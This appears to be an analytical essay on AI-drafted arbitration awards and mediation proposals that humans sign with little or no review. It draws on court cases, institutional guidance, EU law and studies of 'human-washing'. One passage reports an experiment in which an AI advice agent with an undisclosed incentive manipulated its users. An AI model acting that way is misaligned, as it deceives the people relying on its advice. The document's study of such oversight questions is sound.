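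The schedule and fee loosely limit how much work the arbitrator is likely to do. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, which is enough time to review a small case carefully if the arbitrator doesn't have many others that week. The claimant pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the arbitrator's. If, hypothetically, the arbitrator got half of that and charged $400 an hour, it would pay for about three hours of work. The association also claims cost savings of 35–45% and resolutions 20–25% faster. It doesn't break these figures down, so they could come from the arbitrator reading less or from less paperwork for everyone.

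### What the association could publish

The association's rules, questions and answers, and release notes contain no figures on how long arbitrators spend on a case, how often they change a draft, or how much they change it. The association should be able to work out the last two from its records if it keeps the drafts.

To measure the arbitrator's influence, the association should compare the final award with what the AI would have awarded before any human comment, so it would need to have the AI produce that figure and store it. Suppose the AI's analysis points to an award of $5,000, and the arbitrator replies that it has overlooked a clause in the contract. The AI redoes the analysis and drafts an award of $3,500, which the arbitrator signs unchanged. Comparing that draft with the final award would show no human influence, although the arbitrator's comment had lowered the award by $1,500.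 The association should also average the size of the changes and ignore their direction. Otherwise, an arbitrator who adds $1,000 in one case and takes off $1,000 in the next would appear to have had no influence, because the two changes average out to zero.

A party currently has no obvious way to find out what the arbitrator did in a particular case. The association doesn't show parties the draft. Parties can request copies of documents in their case, but the association decides which are confidential. Parties also agree not to call the arbitrator to testify in any lawsuit about the arbitration. Whether a court would treat a barely reviewed award as the arbitrator's own decision is a legal question, and a party who raised it would have little evidence to offer.

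There are good reasons to keep drafts private. A losing party who learned that the AI's draft had favoured her would have a grievance, even if the arbitrator had corrected an obvious error. Arbitrators might also edit less, to avoid complaints, if they knew the parties would see every edit.

The same problem would arise in mediation, and the service already offers something similar. Under the association's rules, the parties can agree at the start that the award will be only advisory. Either side can then reject it, much as they could a mediator's proposal. If the builder and the homeowner chose this option and received a figure of 4,700, the homeowner would want to know whether the arbitrator had worked it out or just left the AI's figure unchanged. But if the association told them that the AI had proposed 5,000, the builder might refuse to take less. The association could avoid this by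 publishing averages over many cases instead. If the homeowner learned, for instance, that arbitrators change one draft in three, typically by a tenth of the sum, she could decide how much weight to give the arbitrator's signature.

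## What the law and professional rules require of the human

A person whom the parties choose to decide their dispute must decide it personally. An arbitrator who signs an AI's draft without studying the case may be breaking this rule, which long predates AI. Lawyers often state it in Latin as *delegatus non potest delegare*, meaning that a person who holds a delegated power may not pass it on. If the builder and the homeowner pick an arbitrator because she spent twenty years inspecting buildings, she can't give the case to someone else, even if that person would decide it better.

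Arbitrators don't have to work alone. They have long used clerks, translators and research assistants, and nobody thinks that an assistant who finds a relevant case has decided the dispute. It is harder to say who may write the award.

### When an assistant writes the award

In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls assisting Peter Reynolds, the arbitrator in a complex South African commercial dispute, while training as a lawyer under him in 1999. Reynolds told Milo what he thought of the dispute and how to craft the award, then restructured and edited Milo's first draft. The losing company discovered this from Reynolds's detailed bill and argued that he had delegated his decision to a clerk. The Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed. The parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction.

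Russia made a similar complaint in the Dutch courts about the awards in the Yukos case. The Hague Court of Appeal was willing to assume that the tribunal's assistant had contributed significantly to the drafting, but found no proof that he had taken part in the decision. Unless the parties had agreed otherwise, the arbitrators could choose how much of the writing to leave to him, provided they made the substantive decisions themselves. According to Mondaq, courts in France, Germany, England, Switzerland and Belgium have consistently dismissed complaints about secretaries.

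An arbitrator could use an AI much as Reynolds used Milo. She would read the papers, decide on $3,500, tell the AI why, and revise what it wrote. These precedents would probably protect her. They would offer less protection if the AI wrote first and she formed a view only while reading its draft, because no person would have directed the drafting.

### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

The leading case on an arbitrator's use of AI is *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026 QCCS 1360), which Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court decided on 22 April 2026. A care home, Centre de Santé Osman, had signed agreements with a public health authority in Montreal in August 2019, but its first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman sought about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for the time its beds had stood ready. The authority refused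 in 2021, and Osman then had 90 days under a national agreement to give written notice of a disagreement. ARIHQ, which represents such homes, sent the notice almost three years later.

The two sides had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten, and the case went to Michel Jeanniot. He heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late. The losing side looked up the authorities he had cited and could not find an article he attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand. Three court decisions did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that an arbitral award he cited did not exist either. He had cited the award as proof that parties could set a 30-day deadline by contract, but the nearest real decision concerned a 30-day deadline set by statute.

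ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to annul the award. They first argued that it violated public policy, because Quebec law forbids contracts from changing the time limit for lawsuits. Sheehan rejected this argument because a court reviewing an award may not ask whether the arbitrator got the law right, and even a "legally tenuous" award can stand.

Their second argument was that Jeanniot had departed from the agreed procedure by delegating part of the decision to an AI. The health authority correctly replied that the statutory grounds for annulment do not include the use of AI. But they do include a serious breach of the agreed procedure, and Sheehan gave several reasons why delegation would be one. Parties choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise and judgment. An arbitrator must keep deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion. Writing out the reasons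 is also part of deciding, because a decision-maker who tries to justify a first impression often discovers that it was wrong.

The last of these reasons bears most directly on AI drafting. If writing tests the decision, an arbitrator who receives finished reasons misses that test, however carefully she reads them. Sheehan's reasoning also conflicts somewhat with that of the Hague court, which treated drafting and deciding as separable. He still allowed research assistants, clerks, translation help and advice from colleagues, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the writing.

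The authority also cited cases in which judges had upheld immigration decisions made with the help of Chinook, an Excel-based program. Sheehan found these cases irrelevant because Chinook only displays an applicant's information, and the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision.

Sheehan decided whether to annul the award by weighing how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the process, and how far it had affected the award. The invented sources were the only authorities in Jeanniot's own reasoning, as the others appeared in his summary of the parties' positions. Sheehan therefore concluded that, on the balance of probabilities, Jeanniot had delegated his authority as arbitrator and given up his role of reviewing the result. He did not need an expert to establish that an AI was involved. He also found that the breach had probably affected the outcome,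 because a party could reasonably believe that checking the sources would have led Jeanniot to reconsider. Sheehan annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. No appeal seems to have been reported.

He also refused to ban AI drafting. He wrote that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI minimally or on a less important issue. A correct decision might stand despite the breach on an ordinary appeal, where a court can examine the merits.

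Jeanniot gives a different account. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, he told a trade publication that he wrote the award himself, from his own assessment of the case, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, he delegated the citations but not the decision. This is quite possible, because legal AI tools do invent sources. McLaughlin's *AI and Mediation* cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in products built for legal research. Sheehan's inference is reasonable but not certain, because fake citations show that nobody checked them but don't establish who decided the case.

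The finding about the outcome is also debatable. When the Quebec Superior Court rejected the public policy argument, it pointed to a real 2012 decision in which the Court of Appeal enforced a 120-day contractual deadline for giving notice of a claim. Jeanniot could have cited that decision and reached the same result. An English court would ask whether he might well have decided differently without the irregularity, so it could have let the award stand. But the 2012 case was about a construction contract, and another arbitrator had reached a different result in a dispute raising the same question as Osman's. A new arbitrator might therefore decide for the care home.

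### An award with no visible mistakes

Jeanniot's award was annulled because anyone with access to a legal database could see its mistakes. If he had asked an AI who should win and adopted its answer, and the AI had cited the real 2012 decision, he would have delegated far more than he says he did, yet the award would very probably have stood. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect too much reliance on an AI when the award contains no such mistakes.

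*LaPaglia v. Valve*, a case in a federal court in California, shows how little evidence a party may have. According to Globes' *Can AI "illusions" invalidate an arbitration award?*, an arbitrator held ten days of hearings in December 2024 on claims by customers of Valve's online game store. He told the lawyers he wanted to issue the award before a trip to the Galapagos Islands. He sent it in the first week of January, shortly after the final written arguments, and boarded his plane the same day.

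One of the losing customers asked the court to vacate the award. He alleged that it contained false factual claims, some of which nobody had raised in the case, and that its wording was vague and repetitive. He also said ChatGPT had confirmed his suspicion that an AI wrote parts of it. He argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his authority by outsourcing the decision, just as if he had given it to another person. In December 2025 the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on whether the arbitrator had used an AI or whether that would have mattered.

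This evidence is much weaker than a list of cases that don't exist. Human lawyers also write vaguely and repeat themselves, and a chatbot's answer about who wrote a text is unreliable. A quickly issued award is more suggestive, but an arbitrator can draft most of it during the hearings. Facts that appear nowhere in the record are the strongest of these clues, though a tired human can also misremember.

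An arbitrator's use of a human assistant is easier to discover than the use of an AI. The losing company in South Africa learned of Milo's draft from the arbitrator's bill, but an AI's work would not appear on a bill as hours. The software's logs would show what an arbitrator asked and when, but a party has no obvious right to see them. Sheehan relied on the secrecy of deliberations as a reason why the arbitrator alone must decide, but that secrecy also makes it harder for anyone to find out whether the arbitrator alone did decide.

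The non-delegation rule legally requires real scrutiny by a particular human, but in practice it mostly gives arbitrators a strong reason to check their citations. An arbitrator who checks every citation but otherwise accepts whatever the AI concludes runs little risk under the rule.

Mayer Brown advises parties to discuss the use of AI with the arbitrator at the outset, and arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they use it. The parties could also agree that the arbitrator will write down her own provisional figure before consulting an AI and file the note with the arbitral institution. A court reviewing the case later would then have better evidence than writing style.

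### What arbitral bodies tell arbitrators

Institutions that run or support arbitrations have published guidance on AI, but it is soft law and binds nobody unless the parties adopt it. Mondaq compares five of these texts and finds that they agree most clearly on banning delegation. They agree less about what the parties should be told.

| Body | What the arbitrator must not hand to an AI | What the parties should learn |
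|---|---|---|
| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators | Decision-making powers | Arbitrators should consult the parties, and not use a tool on which the parties disagree |
| American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) | Reasoned judgment | Any use that materially affects the process or the reasoning |
| Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center | Any part of the personal mandate | No general duty to disclose, but arbitrators must tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record |
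| Vienna International Arbitral Centre | Control over decision-making | The arbitrator decides whether to disclose |
| Stockholm (SCC Arbitration Institute) | The decision | Any use in researching or interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law |

An arbitrator who signs an AI's award unread would breach all five. They differ much more in what the homeowner would find out. In Stockholm the arbitrator should tell her that an AI had helped to apply the law, while in Vienna she might never hear of it. Even from the fullest of these disclosures, she would learn what the AI did but not how long the arbitrator had spent on the draft.

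Most of the texts don't define the point at which help becomes delegation. Mondaq's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence For Its View On Legal Issues?* suggests drawing the line by what the arbitrator asks. A request to find authorities on limitation clauses is research, and so is a request for arguments against the arbitrator's tentative view, if she assesses them herself. But if she asks "Which party has the stronger argument?", she is asking the AI to do the judging. This test is sensible, although an arbitrator who asks only research questions can still be swayed by a one-sided selection of cases.

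The Chartered Institute's guideline is stricter. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* quotes a passage saying that arbitrators should avoid assigning an AI any legal analysis, research or interpretation that "could influence procedural or substantive decisions". Taken literally, this rules out using AI for nearly all useful legal research, since such research is meant to influence the decision. Arbitrators will probably read the passage as a warning to verify what the AI finds, which the guideline also requires.

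The parties can also agree to relax the rule, as they did in Milo's case. Arbitration Matters argues that they may even let an AI make the whole decision, and that a court would then have very little reason to annul the result. Some legal systems would not allow this. In France, for example, only a natural person may serve as an arbitrator. If parties have agreed that a human will review an AI's draft, as users of the AI Arbitrator do, signing it without any review would arguably still breach their agreement, though the parties would have the same trouble proving it.

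### Preparation or intervention?

The non-delegation rule is hard to apply to mediation, because a mediator has no decision to delegate. If the homeowner accepts 5,000 euros, she has made the decision herself, and there is no award for a court to annul. Professional rules could still limit how mediators use an AI, but someone must first decide what kind of act they cover. In a presentation on UNCITRAL's website, McLaughlin asked a panel whether it is preparation or intervention when an AI generates a settlement structure and the mediator presents it "without material modification".

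A mediator's use of AI is arguably a form of preparation. Mediators have always brought ideas from colleagues, books and earlier disputes, usually without saying where they came from, and the parties can reject them. The Singapore International Mediation Centre already uses an AI tool called MAIA to write case chronologies, set out where the parties agree and differ, and draft initial settlement agreements. MAIA takes no part in the sessions. Professionals check everything it produces, and the parties' lawyers revise the draft agreements.

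These safeguards also show that preparation ends when the mediator presents a proposal to the parties, which is an intervention whoever or whatever produced the proposal. A chronology helps the mediator understand the dispute, and a lawyer who revises a draft agreement works for one of the parties. The homeowner has no lawyer. When the mediator tells her that 5,000 seems reasonable, the figure starts to affect what she and the builder will accept, as it would if the mediator had worked it out alone.

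It remains unsettled whether the intervention is the mediator's or the AI's. "Without material modification" is a poor test because a mediator may study the case and leave the AI's figure unchanged, or change it without opening the file. A better test is whether the mediator could explain, without consulting the AI again, why the figure suits the dispute. If she can't, she has only relayed the AI's intervention.

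One option McLaughlin lists for regulating AI in mediation is to set separate standards for case preparation and live sessions. If an AI wrote its proposal the night before a session, the preparation standards would apply, even though its figure might dominate the session. Basing the rules on whether the parties receive the AI's proposal would avoid this problem. Another option is to require mediators to tell parties when and how they use an AI. The homeowner would then know where the figure came from, but not how closely the mediator had examined it.

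Few binding rules currently apply to mediators specifically. McLaughlin describes the International Bar Association's guidelines of June 2025 as the first instrument devoted to AI in mediation. The guidelines are voluntary and cover party autonomy, confidentiality and neutrality. General duties of confidentiality, data protection and professional conduct still apply, but their drafters did not have AI in mind.

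### European rules on decisions that a human merely adopts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the exception is contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision, and demand that a human intervene.

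Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a token gesture, such as a quick signature, and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Of all these rules, the guidelines come closest to a legal definition of nominal involvement.

The EU's Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only helped prepare the decision, which the bank had made. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If SCHUFA's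 argument had succeeded, the applicant might have had no way to find out how the score was calculated, because the bank did not know and SCHUFA claimed to have decided nothing.

By the same reasoning, an AI's figure could count as the decision if arbitrators adopted it in nearly every case. A low override rate would then be a legal problem, although it might only mean that the AI was good and the arbitrators attentive. The judgment doesn't settle how much independent examination would be enough. Article 22 mainly gives individuals the chance to demand real scrutiny from a human afterwards. A building company has no rights under it. It also doesn't easily cover mediation, because a proposal has no legal effect until the homeowner accepts it.

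The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and AI that does similar work in alternative dispute resolution. An explanatory passage in the Act limits the second group to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties, a condition that arbitration clearly meets.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act governs human oversight of high-risk systems. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organization that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell individuals when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. These provisions require that the overseers be able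 to scrutinize the AI and that individuals be told it is involved, but they set no minimum for how much the overseers must scrutinize it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply to the listed uses, including dispute resolution, from 2 December 2027. Until then, an arbitral institution in Europe can let an AI draft its awards without complying with Article 14.

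It is less clear whether the Act will cover mediation. A signed settlement is a contract and so has legal effects, but these come from the parties' own agreement. A mediator who looks for a sum both sides will accept may not be applying the law. An AI that estimates what a court would award the builder fits the definition better than one that searches for a compromise. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a "preparatory task" and pose no significant risk. The developer of a tool that drafts settlement proposals for mediators would have good reason to describe it as preparatory. The answer to McLaughlin's question may then determine whether anyone has to design the tool so that a mediator can effectively oversee it.

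## When nominal human involvement misleads the parties

A mediation service can comply with every rule now in force and still leave the homeowner with a wrong idea of who worked out the figure in her letter. The letter proposes that she pay the builder 5,000 euros, and the mediator's name is at the bottom. If the mediator never opened the file, whether anyone has misled her depends on what she believes about the letter, how she came to believe it, and what she would have done if she had known the truth.

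### What counts as misleading

Someone misleads a party by causing or exploiting a false belief that matters to the party's choice. A belief matters if the party, knowing the truth, might have refused, bargained, asked a question or checked something. Anna believed that the mediator had read her papers. If she had known the truth, she would have pointed out that the letter left out her builder's promise to redo a floor, so her belief mattered even if she would have paid 5,000 in the end.

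Lying is narrower than misleading, because a liar states something she thinks is false. A mediator who writes "I recommend 5,000 euros" is not lying if she is willing to recommend whatever the AI produces. But most readers will take the sentence to mean that she considered the case.

Silence alone doesn't always mislead. The mediator can leave out which word processor produced the letter without misleading the homeowner, because she has no false belief about word processors that affects her decision. But if the mediator's letter has given her a false belief that does affect her decision, saying nothing takes advantage of that belief.

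A party can also be mistaken without anyone misleading her. If the letter says plainly that she is free to refuse and she still thinks the mediator can order her to pay, the mistake is her own. The service becomes responsible if an employee notices the mistake and hurries her into signing.

A service can mislead people without intending to. Someone may have designed the letter's template years ago, when mediators wrote every word, and nobody has thought about the signature since. Intent affects how much we should blame the service, but the homeowner is equally misinformed either way. The letter can also mislead the homeowner when its figure is right, since a court might award exactly 5,000.

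Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish between a human who really influences a case and one who only appears to. They call the appearance "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate an older object, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. In one of their examples, a clerk at an American vehicle registration office turns away a driver because his insurance card is digital instead of paper. The driver expects that a good argument might help because he is facing a person, but the clerk has no power to make an exception. *Strange Loops* calls this human a "bait-and-switch", someone who calms people's concerns without offering them real recourse.

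Unlike the clerk, a mediator who signs without reading has the power to change the figure. If the homeowner wrote back about the missing promise, she might get a proper answer. But she would first have to suspect that something was missing, and the signature makes that less likely because she assumes someone has already checked.

People can also underestimate the human role. Users of Expensify, an app for expense reports, thought software was reading their receipts. Receipts often contain private information, so users were dismayed to learn in 2017 that online workers were transcribing some of them.

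### The charge of human-washing

The word "human-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company makes its products look better for the environment than they are. *Humanwashing* applies it to language that puts an AI system in the best possible light without disclosing its downsides. As a charge against a mediation service, the argument has four steps:

1. Parties accept a proposal partly because they believe that a human judged the matter.
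2. A nominal reviewer did not judge it.
3. Their acceptance therefore rests on a false belief.
4. The people who run the process know this, or should know it.

### Do parties rely on a human having judged?

The court experiments of 2026 seem to refute the claim that nominal human involvement misleads the parties. Chen and colleagues told some participants that the judge's review was brief, and the review still closed the fairness gap. Because these participants had been told the truth, a false belief about the judge's effort can't explain their ratings. If disputants react the same way, a mediation service would lose no acceptance by stating under every signature that its mediator spent two minutes on the case.

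However, participants who are told that a review was brief may still not understand how little it catches. They might picture an experienced judge who would notice any serious mistake at a glance. If such a review catches only one mistake in eight, they would overestimate its value despite knowing how short it was. Researchers could test this by telling participants the share of mistakes caught as well as the time spent.

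*The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of AI disclaimers, gives this reply a little support. It reports that people's trust in paragraphs of advice averaged 3.94 out of 5 over 378 ratings, and that they generally found the advice credible whatever the disclaimer. But the advice may have deserved that trust, in which case the readers understood everything they needed to.

The robot-court experiments of 2022 support the charge more directly. In them, Chen and colleagues traced the human judge's advantage to beliefs about how accurate the decision was and how thoroughly the judge had considered the case. If a mediator signs without reading, the belief about thoroughness is false. Their result is hard to reconcile with the later finding that thoroughness made no difference, unless people think that even a quick look by a human is more thorough than anything a machine does. That belief would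 be odd, since the system has processed every page.

There is better evidence that people care about the AI's role. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust by making the work seem less legitimate. Trust fell even when participants already suspected that AI was involved. *LLM or Human?* (2026) attributes this research to Schilke and Reimann and adds that trust fell less among people with a positive view of AI. It also describes a study in which participants preferred AI-written answers when they didn't know the source, but less strongly once they did.

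Something similar happens with empathy, which matters more in mediation than in most kinds of writing. According to McLaughlin, an AI's replies can make people feel heard, but this effect drops significantly when people know a machine wrote the replies. The largest study he cites on how people perceive an AI's empathy had 6,282 participants.

None of this research concerned disputes, and it measured reactions to an AI's involvement but did not vary how much a human had done. A homeowner might mind that an AI drafted her letter but not care how long the mediator spent on it, or the reverse. She can be wrong about whether an AI drafted it or about how long the mediator spent, and a service that corrects one of these beliefs may not correct the other.

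### Did the reviewer really judge nothing?

A reviewer who changes nothing may still have thought hard about the case. *Humanwashing* suggests that if a human has "no evident effect" on a decision, the claim of human involvement is likely to be human-washing. This rule of thumb is too broad, since it would also cover an attentive mediator who has a good AI and finds nothing to correct.

To support the accusation, a critic needs evidence about what the reviewer did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to discourage or detect rubber-stamping. A service can require reviewers to give written reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing with the AI, show them a range instead of a single figure, keep their workloads manageable, and audit a sample of the cases where they agreed.

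If the AI gives the mediator a range, such as 3,500 to 5,500 euros, choosing a figure takes at least some judgment, although a lazy mediator will always pick the midpoint. A written reason is easier to fake, especially with an AI's help. An auditor is harder to fool if they read the file and then question the mediator about it.

Judging also comes in degrees. A mediator who reads only the draft, and not the papers, can notice a sum that doesn't add up but not a promise that the draft leaves out. The homeowner's belief is then false if she supposed the mediator had done more than this. A service that writes "a mediator has checked this letter for obvious errors" encourages a more modest belief than one that writes "a mediator has carefully considered your case".

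### Would the truth have changed anything?

Parties have always relied on work they couldn't see. Judges have clerks, and courts have allowed arbitrators to use secretaries for drafting. The American Arbitration Association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future* points out that people trust human decision-makers every day without seeing their reasoning, and asks why transparency should be a concern only with AI.

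The parties' important beliefs usually remain true when a clerk drafts a judgment, because a person has read the papers and the judge normally still decides. But if a mediator signs an AI-drafted proposal without reading it, no person has read the homeowner's papers.

The objection is more convincing about drafting alone. If everyone comes to expect that an AI writes such letters, a mediator who doesn't mention it will mislead nobody about who wrote them. It seems too early to assume that people expect this. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites a finding by Draxler and colleagues that writers feel little ownership of text generated by AI but still declare themselves its authors. Readers judge work by the effort they believe went into it, and they take a sender's use of AI as a sign of low effort and insincerity. A mediator may therefore see nothing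 wrong with signing a letter that an AI wrote, while the homeowner takes the signature as evidence that the mediator worked on it.

A false belief about who shaped the proposal may not affect whether someone accepts it. Maria would have accepted anyway, because she wanted a named professional behind the proposal and no more arguing. To find out how many disputants are like Anna and how many like Maria, researchers could ask them who they think shaped the proposal, then reveal the mediator's real role and ask whether they still accept.

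No published study seems to have done either with a human who reviews an AI's proposal. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* suggests a reason: research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates the system rather than the people the decision affects.

In the closest experiment, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants took advice from an AI agent that had an undisclosed incentive. Some of them used an interface that exposed the manipulation as it happened. At the end, the researchers told everyone about the incentive and measured trust again. Ratings of the advice fell in both groups, and on three of the five questions they fell more among participants who had not been warned. Among those the interface had warned, ratings still fell by about a third to a half of a standard deviation. Trust in AI generally also fell in both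 groups between the start and end of the study.

This suggests that finding out later lowers trust, and that the loss can extend beyond the system responsible. But the agent was working against its users, which is much worse than a mediator signing a reasonable proposal without reading it. The ratings also don't show whether anyone would have reversed a decision, which is what matters to a homeowner who has already agreed to pay.

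A study of sign-off could measure that more directly by telling a random half of the participants the truth at the start. This would be better than asking people after they have agreed, since they may stick with a choice simply because they made it. Suppose 80 out of 100 homeowners accept the signed letter, but only 60 out of 100 accept the same letter with a statement that the mediator has not examined the case. Then at least 20 of the 80 acceptances, or a quarter, depended on not knowing this. The true number could be higher, because some people might accept only the letter with the statement.

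### What consent can cure

The people who run the process can also argue that if the homeowner agreed beforehand to consider a proposal from any source, she can hardly complain about where it came from. This defence is stronger in mediation than in arbitration because in mediation she agrees first to the process and later to the terms.

But she can only consent to what she knows about. Someone who ticks a box saying "our mediators use AI tools" has agreed to a mediator who uses AI, not to an AI whose work a mediator signs off on. A commentary on the AI Arbitrator in Mealey's International Arbitration Report (2025) argues that institutions must disclose the extent of the AI's involvement, so that the parties' consent is informed and explicit, and that parties should not be able to waive this disclosure. Even that may not be enough when the mediator only signs off, since the homeowner could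 learn exactly what the AI did and still overestimate what the mediator did.

Consent also requires a real choice. Horton (2024) argues that AI adjudication is more likely to flourish in forced arbitration than in public courts. American law lets companies make arbitration a condition of a contract, so a customer may agree to it without noticing. Unlike a homeowner who picks a mediation service after comparing how each one uses its mediators, that customer hasn't meaningfully accepted a token human review.

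The service can usually find out whether a mediator's review is nominal. Its software can record how long each file was open, and a manager who assigns a mediator forty files a day has a fair idea of how much time each one gets. But the service may prefer not to look, because sign-off costs little and seems to keep approval high. Even nominal involvement can also avoid the letter of rules on "solely" automated decisions, as Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. A service that avoids finding out is as much at fault as one that knows.

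### Four versions of the same letter

Suppose a mediator who studies the builder's case concludes that 5,000 euros is right. The homeowner then receives the same figure whether the mediator's scrutiny was real or token. In either case, the service may disclose the AI's role in the letter ("An AI drafted this proposal, and a mediator has reviewed it") or include only the mediator's name.

| | The service discloses the AI drafting | The service does not disclose it |
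|---|---|---|
| **Real scrutiny** | Not misled | Wrong about who drafted the letter, which may or may not matter to her |
| **Token scrutiny** | Misled about whether a human examined her case | Misled about that, and also wrong about who drafted the letter |

With real scrutiny and disclosure, the homeowner's beliefs are accurate. She may still overestimate how independent the mediator's view was, since a mediator who saw the AI's figure first may have been drawn towards it. But the letter doesn't claim that the mediator worked without the AI's figure.

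If the mediator studied the case but the letter doesn't mention the AI, a disputant who assumes the mediator both assessed the case and wrote the letter is wrong only about the writing. Whether the service has misled her depends on why she trusts the letter. If she wants an experienced person to have weighed both sides, she got that. But if knowing about the AI would have made her read the wording more suspiciously, or object to an AI processing her papers, then the omission affected her choice. A sentence in the letter disclosing the AI's role would remove the doubt.

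Token scrutiny with disclosure is the easiest case to misjudge, because the service looks honest for being open about the AI and the homeowner feels well informed. But the statement "a mediator has reviewed it" leads her to believe, falsely, that somebody examined her case, and she is relying on that examination. Mentioning the AI may even strengthen her belief, because people expect to hear about a human check next.

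When the service discloses nothing and the mediator only signs, the homeowner is wrong about both. The additional mistake may do her little harm, though, because if she relies on the mediator's judgment, she loses the same protection in both versions where the mediator's involvement is token.

Disclosing AI use therefore doesn't solve the problem of sign-off. Most of the arbitral guidance concerns what arbitrators should tell the parties about the AI. That disclosure moves a case from the right side of the table to the left, but not from the bottom to the top. Users of the AI Arbitrator are already on the left because they know that an AI drafts the award. Whether a particular user is misled depends on how much the human arbitrator does.

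The service could also keep the token scrutiny and disclose it. Its letter could say, "An AI worked out this figure. Our mediator has not checked it but will look into anything you think is wrong." A homeowner who got that letter would know to reread her own papers, and Anna would probably mention the floor. However, fewer people might accept.

An honest letter would still leave a human something useful to do. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues list several defences of a "human gloss" on an automated system. It can make the system easier to use, help people through a transition, or soften bad news. In 2019, for example, an American family was upset when a doctor on a robot's video screen told them that their relative was dying. These are reasons to have a mediator deliver and explain an AI's figure, and the mediator can do so kindly without implying that the figure is their own.

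### People who know the truth and feel better anyway

A procedure that seems fair can pacify people even when nobody deceives them. MacCoun describes a settlement conference where the lawyers agreed on terms without their clients. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client might refuse, because she was hoping for a proper hearing. So the judge dressed as he would for a trial and had her testify from the witness chair, with nobody else in the courtroom. She then agreed to the settlement.

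If she thought her testimony could change the terms, the judge took advantage of a false belief, although he may not have said anything untrue. If she only wanted a judge to hear her, he gave her that. MacCoun doesn't report what she believed, and her agreement fits either account. He also describes a request that is harder to read charitably. An insurance executive asked him and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

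An experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), which MacCoun describes, shows that telling people the truth may help little. The experimenter set students' workload for a task. Some students had no say. Others heard a tentative workload, gave their opinions, and got a final one closer to what they wanted. The experimenter told a third group that his decision was final but that he would welcome their comments. He listened and then calmly repeated his decision.

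The students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure as fairest. But those who spoke afterwards also thought it fairer than the students who had no say, and felt that they had more control, even though they had been told plainly that they had none. This supports the suspicion that the participants in the 2026 court experiments knew that the review was brief without fully taking in what that meant. It also suggests that a homeowner who receives the honest letter might read that nobody checked the figure, see a mediator's name, and still feel reassured.

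Lind and colleagues expected the effect to be even more likely where a decision-maker actively hides that people's input makes no difference. MacCoun suggests that researchers can study such cases without first deciding which outcomes are just, by comparing what the signs of a fair procedure lead people to believe with what actually determines the result. For a signed proposal, researchers would compare what the parties think the signature means with the mediator's actual role in setting the figure.

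Some of the worry about human-washing applies even when nobody is misled. Chen and colleagues warn that nominal oversight may legitimize algorithmic processes that are substantively flawed. If people approve of a hybrid process because a human is there, their approval will stay high even when the AI gets worse. A service could then be completely open about its mediators and still have a faulty system that its users' ratings would never reveal.

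### When the mediator takes the blame

Sign-off can also mislead the parties about who is to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may hold a human responsible for the behaviour of an automated system that the human had little control over. The nearest human becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame to protect the system as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

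One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but their instruments were misleading. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

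A mediator who signs AI drafts could end up in a similar position. McCormack, the president of the American Arbitration Association, tells users of the AI Arbitrator that every award remains the human arbitrator's and that a human remains accountable. This promise to the parties is reasonable as long as the arbitrator has the time and information to get the award right.

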